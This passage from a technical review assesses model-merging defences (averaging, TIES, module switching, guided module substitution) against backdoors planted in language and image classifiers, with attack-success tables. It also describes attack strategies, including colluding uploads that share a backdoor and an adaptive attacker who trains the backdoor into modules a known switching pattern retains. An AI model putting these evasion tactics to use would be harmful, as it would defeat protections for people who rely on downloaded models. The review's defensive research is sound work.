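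Another test fits this explanation. Arora and colleagues trained backdoored models and a clean one for three, six or nine epochs (passes through the data) and averaged them in pairs. The highest ASR, 67.3%, came from averaging a backdoored model trained for nine epochs with a clean one trained for three. The defence was weaker whenever the backdoored model had trained for longer than its partner. An attacker can easily arrange this, since training for nine epochs takes only three times as long as training for three.

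Averaging more models seems to solve this problem too. When Arora and colleagues averaged all six models with mixed training lengths, testing 200 of the 729 possible combinations, the ASR generally stayed close to the floor. Their conclusion that the defence works regardless of training length is fair for six models, but the result for pairs contradicts it. Other groups' results also suggest that pairs are unreliable. On AG News, where the floor is about 1%, Li and colleagues found that averages of two models kept an ASR of 14% to 68%.

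The most realistic test used eight BERT-base sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face that Arora and colleagues had not trained or checked. They averaged each backdoored SST-2 model with every possible pair of the eight, giving 28 combinations per backdoored model. The ASR fell substantially for every attack, and for BITE it came close to the floor. Judging by their names, several of the eight were trained on tweets and one on poems, so their training data need not closely match the backdoored model's.

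This test has two gaps. Arora and colleagues report the merged models' ASR but not their accuracy, which could easily fall when two thirds of a film-review classifier's weights come from models for tweets and poems. They also don't suggest that any of the eight models had a backdoor. The test therefore shows that unvetted models can help, but the evidence that backdoored models can help comes from models the researchers poisoned themselves, with triggers they knew to be different.

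### Fisher merging and TIES

Researchers who merge models to improve their skills often use more elaborate rules than a plain average, and Arora and colleagues tried two of them. The first comes from Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, and gives each weight more influence if the model's predictions depend on it strongly. The merged value of weight $j$ is

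$$\theta^{(j)}=\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i F_i^{(j)}\theta_i^{(j)}}{\sum_i \lambda_i F_i^{(j)}},$$

where $\theta_i^{(j)}$ is its value in model $i$, and $\lambda_i$ sets the importance of the whole model. $F_i^{(j)}$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much the predictions of model $i$ react to a small change in that weight.

Computing the Fisher information requires real examples. Matena and Raffel estimate it from each model's own training data, which takes about as much compute as training on the same number of examples. A defender who downloaded the models doesn't have that data and would need a substitute. The choice of data could matter for security. The backdoor is inactive on clean examples, so weights that serve only the backdoor should get little influence in the average. They would probably get more if the Fisher information were computed on the suspect model's real training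 set, a fifth of which was poisoned in these experiments.

The second rule, TIES, keeps only the largest changes in each task vector and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then compares the total size of the upward and downward changes, picks the direction with the larger total, and averages only the changes in that direction. The defender has to choose how many changes to keep and how far to scale the result. According to *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), the standard practice is to choose such settings by accuracy on held-out validation data. If no such data is available, *TIES-Merging* (2023), which introduced the method, recommends keeping the largest 20% of the changes and leaving the result unscaled. These defaults come from tuning on eleven models for other tasks, so a defender can use TIES without data of their own.

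| Dataset | WAG | Fisher merging | TIES | Benign floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 23.1% | 23.5% | 22.8% | 18.4% |
| OLID | 50.5% | 53.3% | 47.2% | 42.4% |
| AG News | 2.8% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| QNLI | 26.5% | 29.1% | 25.7% | 15.4% |

Fisher merging was slightly worse than the plain average on all four datasets, even though it uses extra data. TIES was slightly better than the plain average on three of them, but those tests used six models. TIES did worse than plain averaging when Arora and colleagues combined the suspect model with the IMDB, Yelp and Amazon models. Li and colleagues also found it worse when combining two text classifiers.

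The way TIES averages may explain this. Suppose the backdoor depends on a weight that changed by 0.9 in the suspect model and hardly at all in two others. A plain average of the three leaves a change of about 0.3. TIES discards the two small changes before averaging, which leaves the full 0.9. It was designed to preserve skills that only one model has, and a backdoor is such a skill. With six models, it is more likely that the same weight will have changed a lot in some of the others.

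### Larger language models

Arora and colleagues repeated the classification tests with RoBERTa-large and with Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, two language models from 2023 with about seven billion weights each. To save computing power, they fine-tuned the two larger models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. On SST-2, averaging cut the mean ASR from about 95% to 17% for both larger models. On QNLI, it cut the mean ASR from about 98% to 19% for Llama2 and from about 99% to 13% for Mistral.

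The floors for Llama2 and Mistral are missing, so it is hard to say how much of the backdoors survived in those models. For RoBERTa-large, Li and colleagues measured floors on SST-2 in similar experiments. HiddenKiller ended about two points above the floor from those experiments, BadNet about four and LWS about nine.

These tests still used the models as classifiers. Arora and colleagues also tried three attacks on models trained to follow instructions, averaging one backdoored model with one clean model each time.

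| What the attack does | Clean model | Backdoored model | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes texts with a trigger phrase count as positive | 15% | 92% | 18% |
| Makes the model write a fixed harmful string after a trigger phrase | 0.0% | 98.5% | 2.0% |
| Makes the model mention McDonald's in its answers | 0.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% |

Two models were enough here, although they were not enough for BERT-base. They might have been enough for the second attack because the model has to write a particular string, which a modest change to the weights can spoil, whereas a classifier only has to pick the wrong one of two answers. That would not explain why two were enough for the first attack, which also ends in a choice of label. Arora and colleagues took the backdoored models for the second attack from a public competition and knew no details of how their makers had built them.

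All three tests assume that the defender has a clean model of the same kind. For the second attack, that clean model did better than the merged one on everything Arora and colleagues measured. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the clean model scored 61.8%, the backdoored one 50.0% and the merged one 55.5%. Merging them makes sense only if the defender doesn't know which of the two is clean, or if the suspect model has a skill the clean one lacks. The experiments did not include such a skill, so they do not show whether it would survive merging.

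### What "free" leaves out

Arora and colleagues titled their paper *Here's a Free Lunch* because people already merge models to improve them and get the protection as a bonus. Averaging takes little compute, but someone had to collect data and train each model. In the test with different review sites, the defender used no reviews, but the three added models were trained on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews that other people had labelled. If suitable models don't exist, the defender has to train them, which takes the clean data that averaging was supposed to replace. With that data, it would be simpler to train and use one clean model.

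An older way to get a similar benefit from several models is to run them all and combine their answers. If five models have five different triggers, a text with one trigger activates the backdoor in only one model, and the other four outvote it. The models do not need to share an architecture. Arora and colleagues did not include this method in their comparisons. It requires running every input through every model, and Matena and Raffel point out that a merged model avoids this. One advantage of averaging over voting is therefore that it takes less computation per input, but it limits much more which models can be combined.

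A defender needs homologous models for the same task, and these can be hard to find on Hugging Face because developers often do not say which pre-trained weights they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 1.86 million models on the site, but *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) cites an analysis of 63,000 models in which developers named the base model for only 30.2%. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of the models on the site have no description page and fewer than 15% come with an accuracy figure. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found missing information even in the descriptions of widely downloaded sentiment classifiers, the kind of model that Arora and colleagues relied on.

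A defender can check some of this. The architecture is visible in the files, and if a model started from public pre-trained weights, its weights should differ from them only slightly. Accuracy is harder to check because it requires labelled examples, and a defender who uses them to test the merged model or choose the other models to average is no longer working without data.

The defender can't check directly whether the models' triggers differ, because they don't know any of the triggers. An attacker could upload several models with the same backdoor, but models could also share one by accident. Arora and colleagues note that people may unknowingly publish backdoored models after training on a poisoned public dataset. All models trained on that dataset would have the same backdoor, and the most natural partners for a suspect model are others trained on the same data. In the example with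 $c = 2$ and $b = 7$, a defender who averages six models fails if even one of the other five shares the suspect model's backdoor. Partners trained on different datasets should be safer in this respect, although they protect less well when there are only one or two of them.

Near-copies are a milder version of the same problem, since someone may fine-tune a model briefly and upload it under a new name. Two of the eight Hugging Face models in Arora and colleagues' test came from the same uploader and had almost the same name. If a model has a backdoor, a near-copy of it may well have it too.

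The number of independent models a defender can find to average with the suspect one depends mostly on how common the task is. Matena and Raffel found five fine-tuned versions of BERT-base on Hugging Face for each of three tasks, but all three were standard benchmarks. Li and colleagues estimate that averaging typically needs three to six homologous models. A defender could find that many for film-review sentiment in an afternoon, but there may be no second model for a task as specific as sorting one hospital's referral letters.

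## Switching whole modules between suspect models

Averaging protects much less well with two models than with six, and for many tasks a defender will find only two. Li and colleagues designed the module-switching defence (MSD) for this case and presented it at ICLR 2026. MSD builds a new model by taking some modules whole from one suspect model and the rest from the other, instead of blending their weights. The two models must be homologous, but both may contain backdoors.

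### Breaking a path through the network

In this scheme, each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has six modules. Four are the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention block, which lets each word draw on the other words. The other two form the feed-forward block, which processes each word separately. A backdoor needs some modules to detect its trigger and others to carry the signal until it changes the answer. Li and colleagues reason that replacing some modules along this path with the same modules from another model should interrupt it. The other model's backdoor does no harm if its path runs through different modules.

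The ordinary skill also depends on many modules working together, but the two models' modules should still be compatible because both models learned the same task from the same starting weights. Other researchers use this kind of compatibility to combine skills. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that combines the top and bottom layers of a network fine-tuned on a language with the middle layers of one fine-tuned on mathematics. The two networks had trained only briefly, which probably kept their layers compatible. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) extends the idea to individual attention and feed-forward modules.

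The assumption that two backdoors rarely occupy the same modules has weaker support. Li and colleagues did not measure it, and two other groups have found more overlap than it implies. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, trained pairs of backdoors into language models and measured the cosine similarity between the changes each trigger caused in the network's internal activity. A similarity of 1 means the changes have the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for different kinds. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, compared the weight changes from different BadNets backdoors in CLIP image models and found a similarity of about 0.4 to 0.5.

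Switching might still work. Iwahana and colleagues put both backdoors into one model and designed both to make it comply with harmful requests, so similar activity late in the network is unsurprising. The similarity varied more in the early layers, where the network presumably recognises the trigger. A switched model could separate the modules that recognise a trigger from those that respond to it.

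### The two-layer theorem

Li and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about a network of two linear layers. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the pre-trained weights, and let fine-tuning add $\Delta W_1^i$ and $\Delta W_2^i$ in model $i$. If the product of the two changes is small enough to ignore, the model's output for an input $x$ is

$$W_2W_1x + W_2\,\Delta W_1^i\,x + \Delta W_2^i\,W_1x.$$

For two models $i$ and $j$, define

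$$a = W_2(\Delta W_1^i-\Delta W_1^j)\,x,\qquad b = (\Delta W_2^i-\Delta W_2^j)\,W_1x.$$

Here $a$ is the difference in output that comes from the first layers, and $b$ is the difference that comes from the second. The two models' outputs differ by $a+b$. The averaged model lies halfway between them, so its distances from the two originals add up to $|a+b|$. A switched model with the first layer of $i$ and the second layer of $j$ differs from $i$ by $b$ and from $j$ by $a$, so its distances add up to $|a|+|b|$. The opposite switch gives the same total. The theorem says that switching takes the model at least as far from the two backdoored originals as averaging does:

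$$|a+b|\;\le\;|a|+|b|.$$

This is the triangle inequality.

If $a=3$, $b=-2$ and model $j$ outputs 0, then model $i$ outputs 1. The average gives 0.5, and its distances from the two models' outputs add up to 1. The model with the first layer of $i$ and the second of $j$ gives 3, which is 2 away from $i$ and 3 away from $j$. The opposite switch gives −2, which is 3 away from $i$ and 2 away from $j$. Both switched models have a total distance of 5. If $b$ were 2 instead of −2, averaging and switching would both have a total distance of 5, and the theorem would not guarantee any advantage from switching.

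However, a model can be far from two backdoored models and still be unsafe. Suppose the numbers in the example measure how strongly each model pushes a triggered input towards the attacker's answer. The originals score 0 and 1, and the switched models score 3 and −2. Both switched models have the same total distance from the originals, but the one scoring −2 is the safest of the four and the one scoring 3 is the most dangerous.

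The two switched outputs also have the same sum as the originals, since $3-2=0+1$. Li and colleagues prove this identity for the linear network and use it to argue that switching keeps a model useful. They define the loss of usefulness as the departure from the pre-trained network's output. In their setup, that departure is also the backdoor term, so the identity also means that switching leaves the backdoor total across the two models unchanged, and a defender gains only by picking the right one of the two switched models.

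Li and colleagues infer from the theorem that at least one switched model is farther from the backdoors than the average is, and they use this to motivate a selection step. But both switched models have the same total, $|a|+|b|$, so the defender can't use the theorem to choose between them and needs other evidence.

The omitted product is small even in RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer language model, where Li and colleagues measured it at below 4% of the other terms in the query and key matrices. The assumption that the network is linear is a more serious problem, because a backdoor that stays inactive until a trigger appears is nonlinear. In their simulations of 1,000 pairs of two-layer networks, switching still moved the models farther from the backdoors with three common nonlinear functions between the layers. But the simulated backdoors were random numbers with no trigger, so only experiments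 on real models can show whether the attack success rate falls.

### Searching for a switching pattern

RoBERTa-large has 144 modules, which gives about $2\times10^{43}$ ways to fill the positions from two models. Li and colleagues score each pattern by how thoroughly it breaks up possible paths. A pattern loses points for:

- neighbouring modules in the same layer that come from the same model, such as the query and key matrices;
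- modules from the same model where one layer feeds into the next;
- modules from the same model that are linked by a residual connection, which carries a signal past the layers in between (this penalty halves with each layer of distance);
- taking more modules of any type from one model than from the other.

It gains a point for each different arrangement of modules within a layer.

An evolutionary search then starts from random patterns, makes small random changes to the better ones, and keeps those with the highest scores. Two million rounds took 2.6 hours on one desktop processor. The search uses neither data nor model weights, so the defender runs it once per architecture. Li and colleagues used a single pattern for RoBERTa-large, BERT-large and DeBERTa-v3-large. Merging two models with a finished pattern takes 16 seconds, compared with 10 for averaging.

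Switching helps only if the switching pattern is good. When Li and colleagues stopped the search early, the resulting pattern scored −94.2. Combining a BadNet model with a clean one using this pattern gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 39.4%, no better than the 39.3% from averaging. The pattern from the full search scored −75.0 and gave an ASR of 12.2%.

Among good patterns, though, the score only weakly predicts which will remove backdoors best. Two more full searches from different random starting points produced patterns that scored −76.5 and −72.0. On a BadNet and an InsertSent model, the three patterns left average ASRs of 22.0%, 23.5% and 30.0%, while averaging left 31.9%. The main experiments use the pattern that left 22.0%, which does not have the highest score of the three, so the published results may slightly overstate how well the method works.

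Li and colleagues also repeated the search without some of the rules. Leaving out the rule about consecutive layers raised the ASR by 16.9 points on average across three pairs of models. Leaving out the rule about residual connections raised it by 9.6 points, and leaving out the rule about neighbours within a layer made almost no difference on average. The breaks between layers therefore seem to provide most of the protection, although each figure comes from only one pattern, and results vary by several points between patterns.

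### Choosing the final model takes clean data

Each pattern gives two candidates, because the two models can exchange roles. To choose between them, Li and colleagues first guess the attacker's target class. For each suspect model and for the average of the two, they adjust a random input until the model assigns it to a given class. They then compare the model's internal representation of this input with its representations of clean examples from other classes. In a backdoored model, the input adjusted for the target class should pick up features of the trigger, which should make its representation unusually different from those of clean examples. They take the class with the largest total difference as the suspected target.

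Next, they run clean examples from the other classes through both candidates. They keep the candidate whose representations are least like the artificial input that the averaged model produced for the suspect class.

The defence needs no retraining, but this step needs clean, labelled data, by default 50 examples per class. That is 100 sentences for SST-2, which has two classes, and would be 10,000 images for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200. Those images would make up 10% of the training set, while methods based on fine-tuning usually assume 5%.

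The table shows average ASRs on SST-2 with RoBERTa-large. The floor is the mean of the two attacks' benign floors. If one of the models is clean, the floor is the benign floor of the other model's attack.

| Models combined | Averaging | Switching, chosen candidate | Switching, rejected candidate | Benign floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet and InsertSent | 31.9% | 22.0% | 31.2% | 3.2% |
| BadNet and LWS | 62.2% | 40.4% | 72.4% | 8.5% |
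| BadNet and HiddenKiller | 46.5% | 34.1% | 48.5% | 10.3% |
| InsertSent and LWS | 29.2% | 25.8% | 30.3% | 7.5% |
| InsertSent and HiddenKiller | 20.5% | 19.4% | 19.2% | 9.4% |
| LWS and HiddenKiller | 51.1% | 52.9% | 49.6% | 14.7% |
| BadNet and a clean model | 39.3% | 12.2% | – | 4.1% |
| InsertSent and a clean model | 5.5% | 4.1% | – | 2.2% |
| LWS and a clean model | 43.3% | 39.0% | – | 12.8% |
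| HiddenKiller and a clean model | 24.9% | 25.5% | – | 16.5% |

Over the six pairs of backdoored models, the chosen candidates had a mean ASR of 32.4%, compared with 41.9% for the rejected ones and 40.2% for averaging. A defender without clean data would have to choose between the candidates at random, which would give a mean ASR of 37.2%. Switching alone therefore accounts for 3.0 points of the improvement over averaging, and choosing with clean examples accounts for the other 4.8. The random-choice result is close to what the two-layer identity suggests, since the two candidates together should be about as dangerous as the models they came from. For BadNet and LWS, choosing the wrong candidate would give an ASR ten points higher than averaging.

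The selection step does not need all 50 examples. Li and colleagues repeated three of the pairs on RoBERTa-large, BERT-large and DeBERTa-v3-large with 20 examples per class (40 sentences in all). Some results got worse and others improved, but the mean ASR over the nine cases stayed at 40.3%, compared with 50.3% for averaging. Labelling 40 sentences takes a few minutes, so the data requirement is small for a two-class task.

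### How much switching gains over averaging

Switching beat averaging in eight of the ten cases in the table and kept clean accuracy between 95.8% and 96.2%, about the same as a model that was never poisoned. Nearly all of the gain came from the four cases that include a model backdoored with BadNet, the attack that inserts rare words. In those cases, switching lowered the average ASR by about 18 points more than averaging did, compared with 1.3 points more in the other six. The theory doesn't predict this difference. A rare-word trigger may depend on a narrower path through the model than a change of sentence structure does, which would make it easier to break.

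The advantage also shrinks when the attacker poisons less of the training data. At the 20% poisoning rate used in most of the experiments, switching beat averaging by an average of 14.7 points over the three pairs that combine BadNet with another attack. At 10%, the advantage was 7.9 points. At 1%, switching did one point worse than averaging, and for BadNet and InsertSent it left an ASR of 50.9%, compared with 42.8% for averaging. An attacker who wants to escape notice would choose a low rate, so 1% is probably the more realistic test.

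Li and colleagues also tested all six pairs of backdoored models on AG News and on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Switching lowered the mean ASR from 50.6% to 43.4% on AG News and from 51.4% to 45.7% on MNLI. The floors are 1.0% and 22.1%, respectively, which means that much of the backdoor effect survived on both datasets. Nearly all of the remaining ASR on AG News is due to the backdoors.

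On AG News, DARE, another merging method, worked much better than switching when one of the two models was clean. DARE randomly drops part of each task vector and enlarges the rest to compensate. It left a mean ASR of 11.7% over the four attacks, compared with 31.7% for switching. When both models were backdoored, DARE often removed one backdoor and left the other. For example, it cut the ASR of LWS to 1.2% but left that of InsertSent at 99.6%. The merged model presumably stays close to one of its two sources, which helps only if that source is clean.

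Adding a third model lowers ASR more than switching modules does. When Li and colleagues combined three backdoored models on SST-2, the mean ASR over the four possible combinations was 14.3% with averaging and 13.8% with switching. Switching with only two models left an ASR of 32.4%. A defender who can find a third model with a different backdoor can therefore use averaging and skip both the search and the clean examples.

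### Image classifiers

For images, Li and colleagues tested a 12-layer vision transformer with two attacks, BATT and PhysicalBA. BATT's trigger is a transformation of the whole picture, such as a rotation, while PhysicalBA is meant for triggers photographed in the real world. The table gives clean accuracy and the average ASR of the two attacks.

| Dataset and models | Averaging: accuracy / ASR | Switching: accuracy / ASR |
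|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNet and PhysicalBA | 99.0% / 39.5% | 98.7% / 18.5% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet and BATT | 98.9% / 26.4% | 98.7% / 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, BATT and PhysicalBA | 98.9% / 18.4% | 98.8% / 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet and BATT | 98.7% / 16.3% | 98.7% / 14.7% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet and WaNet | 98.7% / 12.2% | 98.7% / 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet and PhysicalBA | 98.8% / 10.2% | 98.7% / 10.2% |
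| Tiny-ImageNet, BadNet and PhysicalBA | 88.5% / 47.2% | 84.8% / 38.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BadNet and WaNet | 88.2% / 8.6% | 84.2% / 0.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BadNet and BATT | 87.3% / 0.1% | 86.8% / 0.1% |

On CIFAR-10, a model that was never poisoned had an ASR of about 10% for three of the four attacks and 7.7% for BATT. Averaging brought the ASR to within about two percentage points of these values for two of the six pairs, BadNet with WaNet and WaNet with PhysicalBA. Switching did so for the same two pairs and for BATT with PhysicalBA.

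Switching loses more accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet. Averaging raised accuracy above the backdoored models' 85.8%, as merging often does, while two of the three switched models fell slightly below it, about four points behind averaging. With the convolutional ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both methods reduced the ASR to between 10% and 12%, and switching was again less accurate than averaging, by nearly two points.

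All of these models are classifiers. Li and colleagues leave models that generate text to later work, because backdoors operate differently in them.

### Models that share a backdoor

An attacker can undermine averaging by uploading several models with the same backdoor, which Li and colleagues call collusion. They tested it with four models, two with one backdoor and two with another.

| Backdoors, two models each | Averaging four | Switching four | Switching two, one of each |
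|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet and InsertSent | 31.9% | 20.5% | 22.0% |
| BadNet and LWS | 62.2% | 55.7% | 40.4% |
| BadNet and HiddenKiller | 46.4% | 33.3% | 34.1% |

Averaging four such models gave the same ASRs as averaging two, because each backdoor still has half of the total weight. Switching did better than averaging in all three cases, but the two extra models did not help it much either, and they raised its ASR by 15 points for BadNet and LWS. One likely reason is that the search treats the four models as different sources, so it sometimes puts modules from two models with the same backdoor next to each other. A defender who notices that two models are near-copies would do better to drop one.

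The test always includes a second model with a different backdoor, which gives the defence other modules to switch to. If a defender has only two models and both have the same trigger and target, there may be no safe module to take. If one model is a copy of the other, every switching pattern reproduces the original backdoored model.

One of the image pairs may come close to testing this by accident. For BadNet and PhysicalBA on CIFAR-10, the two ASRs agree to within 0.1 points under every merging method, which suggests that the two test triggers are nearly identical. Averaging worked less well on this pair than on any other CIFAR-10 pair, but switching cut the ASR to 18.5%. Switching can apparently weaken an overlapping backdoor when the two networks have learned to detect the trigger in different ways.

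Li and colleagues combined two SST-2 models that share the BadNet trigger but have opposite target labels. Averaging the models left attack success rates of 78.0% for one target and 2.4% for the other. Switching modules left 38.7% and 16.0%, which is a lower mean but a worse result for the second target. This case is easier than combining two models with the same target, because the two backdoors push predictions toward opposite labels.

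Triggers with different targets are also a problem, because the selection step looks for only one suspect class. When BadNet targeted "negative" and InsertSent targeted "positive", switching lowered BadNet's ASR from 47.2% to 20.0% but InsertSent's only from 71.2% to 65.9%.

### Attackers who know the pattern

A fixed pattern for each architecture is convenient for the defender, but an attacker can learn which modules it takes from each model. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the pattern from the main experiments. This attacker freezes the modules that the pattern would discard and continues training the others on poisoned data, so that the backdoor ends up in the modules the defense retains.

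They combined this adapted BadNet model with an ordinary InsertSent model, using the patterns from the two other full searches. One pattern left an average ASR of 14.3% and the other 31.5%, compared with 34.5% for averaging. They did not report the ASR for the pattern that the attacker had prepared for, so it is unclear how effective the attack is when the defender uses that pattern.

Li and colleagues propose that the defender run a new search from a different random start. This takes another 2.6 hours and works only if the new pattern really differs from the old one. They point out that their three patterns agree at only 10 of the 144 positions, but low agreement does not guarantee a real difference, because a pattern and its mirror image agree nowhere and yet produce the same two candidates. An attacker could also train a backdoor against many patterns at once, and the experiments do not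 test this.

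## Guided replacement of modules from one second model

Guided Module Substitution (GMS) searches for a replacement pattern that suits the suspect model, testing each candidate on suspect data, whereas Li and colleagues' module switching uses one fixed pattern for every pair of models with the same architecture. Tong and colleagues published GMS in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a language processing conference. GMS needs only one proxy model, which may have been trained on a different dataset and may even have its own backdoor.

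### Averaging with a single proxy

With only one proxy, the other merging methods leave most of the backdoor in place. Tong and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on SST-2 with 20% of the data poisoned, then averaged each backdoored model with a clean one trained on IMDB film reviews. The ASR after averaging was 56.2% to 84.4%, depending on the attack. On AG News, with a proxy trained on BBC articles, it was 78.0% to 97.8%. TIES and DARE did worse on both datasets, with no ASR below 88%.

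The BBC model is much less accurate on AG News articles, so the poor result on AG News fits the earlier evidence that a weakly trained partner model protects less.

### Scoring a candidate

GMS builds candidate models by copying some modules from the proxy into the suspect model. It gives each candidate $M$ the score

$$(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{asr}}(M)+\alpha\,\bigl(1-\Delta_{\text{acc}}(M)\bigr),$$

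where $\Delta_{\text{asr}}$ is the fall in ASR compared with the suspect model and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ is the fall in clean accuracy. The default $\alpha$ is 0.4, so lowering the ASR by one point is worth 1.5 points of accuracy.

The defender estimates both quantities from the untrusted training data. The "clean" set is a random sample, so it contains about the same proportion of poison as the training data. For the "poisoned" set, GMS takes the examples the suspect model classifies most confidently, because backdoored models tend to be overconfident on poisoned inputs. An earlier version of the paper used SEEP to pick them, a detector that uses records of how the model learned each example.

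Poisoned training examples contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label, so the defender can estimate the ASR without knowing what the trigger is. A small part of the training set is enough, such as 1%, or about 670 sentences for SST-2.

### The greedy search

GMS starts by taking every module from the proxy, which should remove the backdoor, and then restores modules from the suspect model to recover accuracy. In each round, it tries restoring one whole type of module (such as every query matrix) or one whole layer at a time, and keeps the change with the best score. It stops after five rounds in a row without a new best score, or when only one module is left to restore, and returns the best candidate it has found.

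This example uses a toy model with three layers, each with an attention module and a feed-forward module. The suspect model has 95% accuracy and 100% ASR, and its backdoor depends mostly on the feed-forward module in layer 2. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Round | Given back to the suspect model | Accuracy / ASR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attention in all layers | 92% / 6% | 0.952 |
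| 1 | Feed-forward in all layers | 93% / 90% | 0.452 |
| 1 | Layer 1 | 89% / 5% | 0.946 |
| 1 | Layer 2 | 90% / 70% | 0.560 |
| 1 | Layer 3 | 89% / 8% | 0.928 |
| 2 | Attention, and layer 1 | 94% / 6% | 0.960 |
| 2 | Attention, and layer 2 | 93% / 95% | 0.422 |
| 2 | Attention, and layer 3 | 93% / 9% | 0.938 |
| 3 | Attention, layer 1 and layer 2 | 94% / 97% | 0.414 |
| 3 | Attention, layer 1 and layer 3 | 95% / 7% | 0.958 |

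The first score is $0.6\times0.94+0.4\times0.97=0.952$, the best in its round, so GMS restores the suspect model's attention modules. It restores layer 1 in round 2. In round 3, restoring layer 3 as well would raise both accuracy and ASR by a point, which would lower the score slightly. GMS therefore returns the best model from round 2, which has the proxy's feed-forward modules in layers 2 and 3 and the suspect model's own modules everywhere else.

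For RoBERTa-large, the search tests fewer than 500 candidates and takes four minutes on one graphics processor. It only tests patterns that replace the same types of module in every affected layer. For example, it cannot replace just the query matrix in layer 3 and just a feed-forward matrix in layer 9.

### Results on RoBERTa-large

The table shows clean accuracy and ASR, averaged over three runs. The proxy is the IMDB model for SST-2 and the BBC model for AG News.

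| Dataset and attack | Suspect model | Averaged with the proxy | GMS | Proxy alone | Benign floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BadNet | 96.0% / 100.0% | 94.8% / 84.4% | 91.6% / 4.5% | 89.1% / 7.4% | 4.1% |
| SST-2, InsertSent | 96.3% / 100.0% | 95.2% / 60.1% | 92.5% / 1.9% | 89.1% / 4.3% | 2.2% |
| SST-2, LWS | 95.4% / 98.0% | 94.8% / 58.8% | 91.7% / 9.7% | 89.1% / 10.8% | 12.8% |
| SST-2, HiddenKiller | 95.7% / 96.5% | 92.5% / 56.2% | 91.2% / 10.4% | 89.1% / 13.7% | 16.5% |
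| AG News, BadNet | 95.1% / 99.9% | 94.1% / 92.7% | 91.0% / 2.5% | 70.2% / 1.5% | 1.9% |
| AG News, InsertSent | 95.3% / 99.6% | 94.4% / 97.8% | 92.6% / 2.4% | 70.2% / 1.7% | 0.5% |
| AG News, LWS | 94.5% / 99.6% | 93.9% / 78.0% | 91.7% / 3.2% | 70.2% / 1.8% | 0.5% |
| AG News, HiddenKiller | 95.1% / 100.0% | 94.3% / 90.9% | 90.4% / 6.5% | 70.2% / 3.4% | 1.1% |

GMS brought the ASR close to the floor or below it in every case. The 58.8% for LWS is the result of averaging, according to the paper's table, although the paper's text attributes it to Z-Def, a method that filters the training data. Z-Def left an ASR of 97.3%. For LWS on SST-2, GMS lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 91.7%, so the error rate rose from 4.6% to 8.3%, although Tong and colleagues describe the harm to accuracy as minor.

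A defender who has a clean proxy could also discard the suspect model and use the proxy alone. On SST-2, this would lose only two to three and a half points of accuracy compared with GMS. GMS's gain over the proxy was a little over two points on MNLI and almost nothing on OLID, where the proxy already scored 84.4%. GMS is clearly worthwhile only on AG News, where the proxy is useless on its own and GMS is more than 20 points more accurate.

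OLID was also the hardest dataset for removal. GMS left HiddenKiller with an ASR of 64.2%, compared with a floor of 53.6%, even though Tong and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ to 0.1 to favour removal. They recommend that setting based on accuracy and ASR curves for different values of $\alpha$. A defender could only approximate these curves with the two proxy sets.

On BERT-base, GMS used the suspect data and two models to reach about the same ASR as averaging six models. GMS with the IMDB proxy left an average ASR of 16.9% over the four attacks on SST-2, compared with 17.0% for averaging in the six-model experiment by Arora and colleagues. Averaging did not lower accuracy, but GMS lowered it from 92.1% to 87.6%. The IMDB proxy alone had a lower ASR than the GMS model for all four attacks, and its accuracy was 85.4%.

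### Weaker poisoning, other proxies and attempts to restore the backdoor

GMS removed backdoors less completely when the attacker had poisoned less data. Against BadNet on SST-2, it left an ASR of 4.5% at poisoning rates of 20% and 10%, but 12.4% at 5%. The floor is 4.1%, so part of the backdoor survived at the 5% rate. Tong and colleagues did not test 1%, the rate at which module switching lost its advantage over averaging.

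The choice of proxy matters somewhat. On SST-2, LWS kept an ASR of 23.2% with a proxy trained on Yelp reviews, 20.1% with one trained on Amazon reviews, and 12.6% with one trained on IMDB. All three proxies worked well against BadNet and InsertSent.

Tong and colleagues also tried to restore the BadNet backdoor by fine-tuning the repaired model on 0.1% of the poisoned training set, about 67 sentences, of which some 13 contained the trigger. The ASR rose from 3.8% to 11.9%. It rose almost as much in a model that had never been poisoned, from 4.1% to 9.5%, so the repaired model can have kept little of the old backdoor. They contrast this with the averaged model, whose ASR rose from 84.4% to 98.2%, but that model still had most of its backdoor before the fine-tuning.

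If the suspect model has no backdoor, GMS barely changes its accuracy, which went from 95.9% to 95.8% on SST-2 and from 95.2% to 95.3% on AG News. With no backdoor to remove, the search gains little from keeping the proxy's modules.

### Language models with seven billion parameters

Tong and colleagues repeated the SST-2 tests on three larger language models, still using them as classifiers. They trained the models with LoRA, so GMS replaced only the matrices that LoRA added. The table shows averages across the four attacks.

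| Model | Suspect model's ASR | GMS: accuracy / ASR | Never-poisoned model: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.7% | 91.9% / 6.7% | 96.7% / 9.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.7% | 92.1% / 5.2% | 97.1% / 7.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98.6% | 93.4% / 11.3% | 97.0% / 9.6% |

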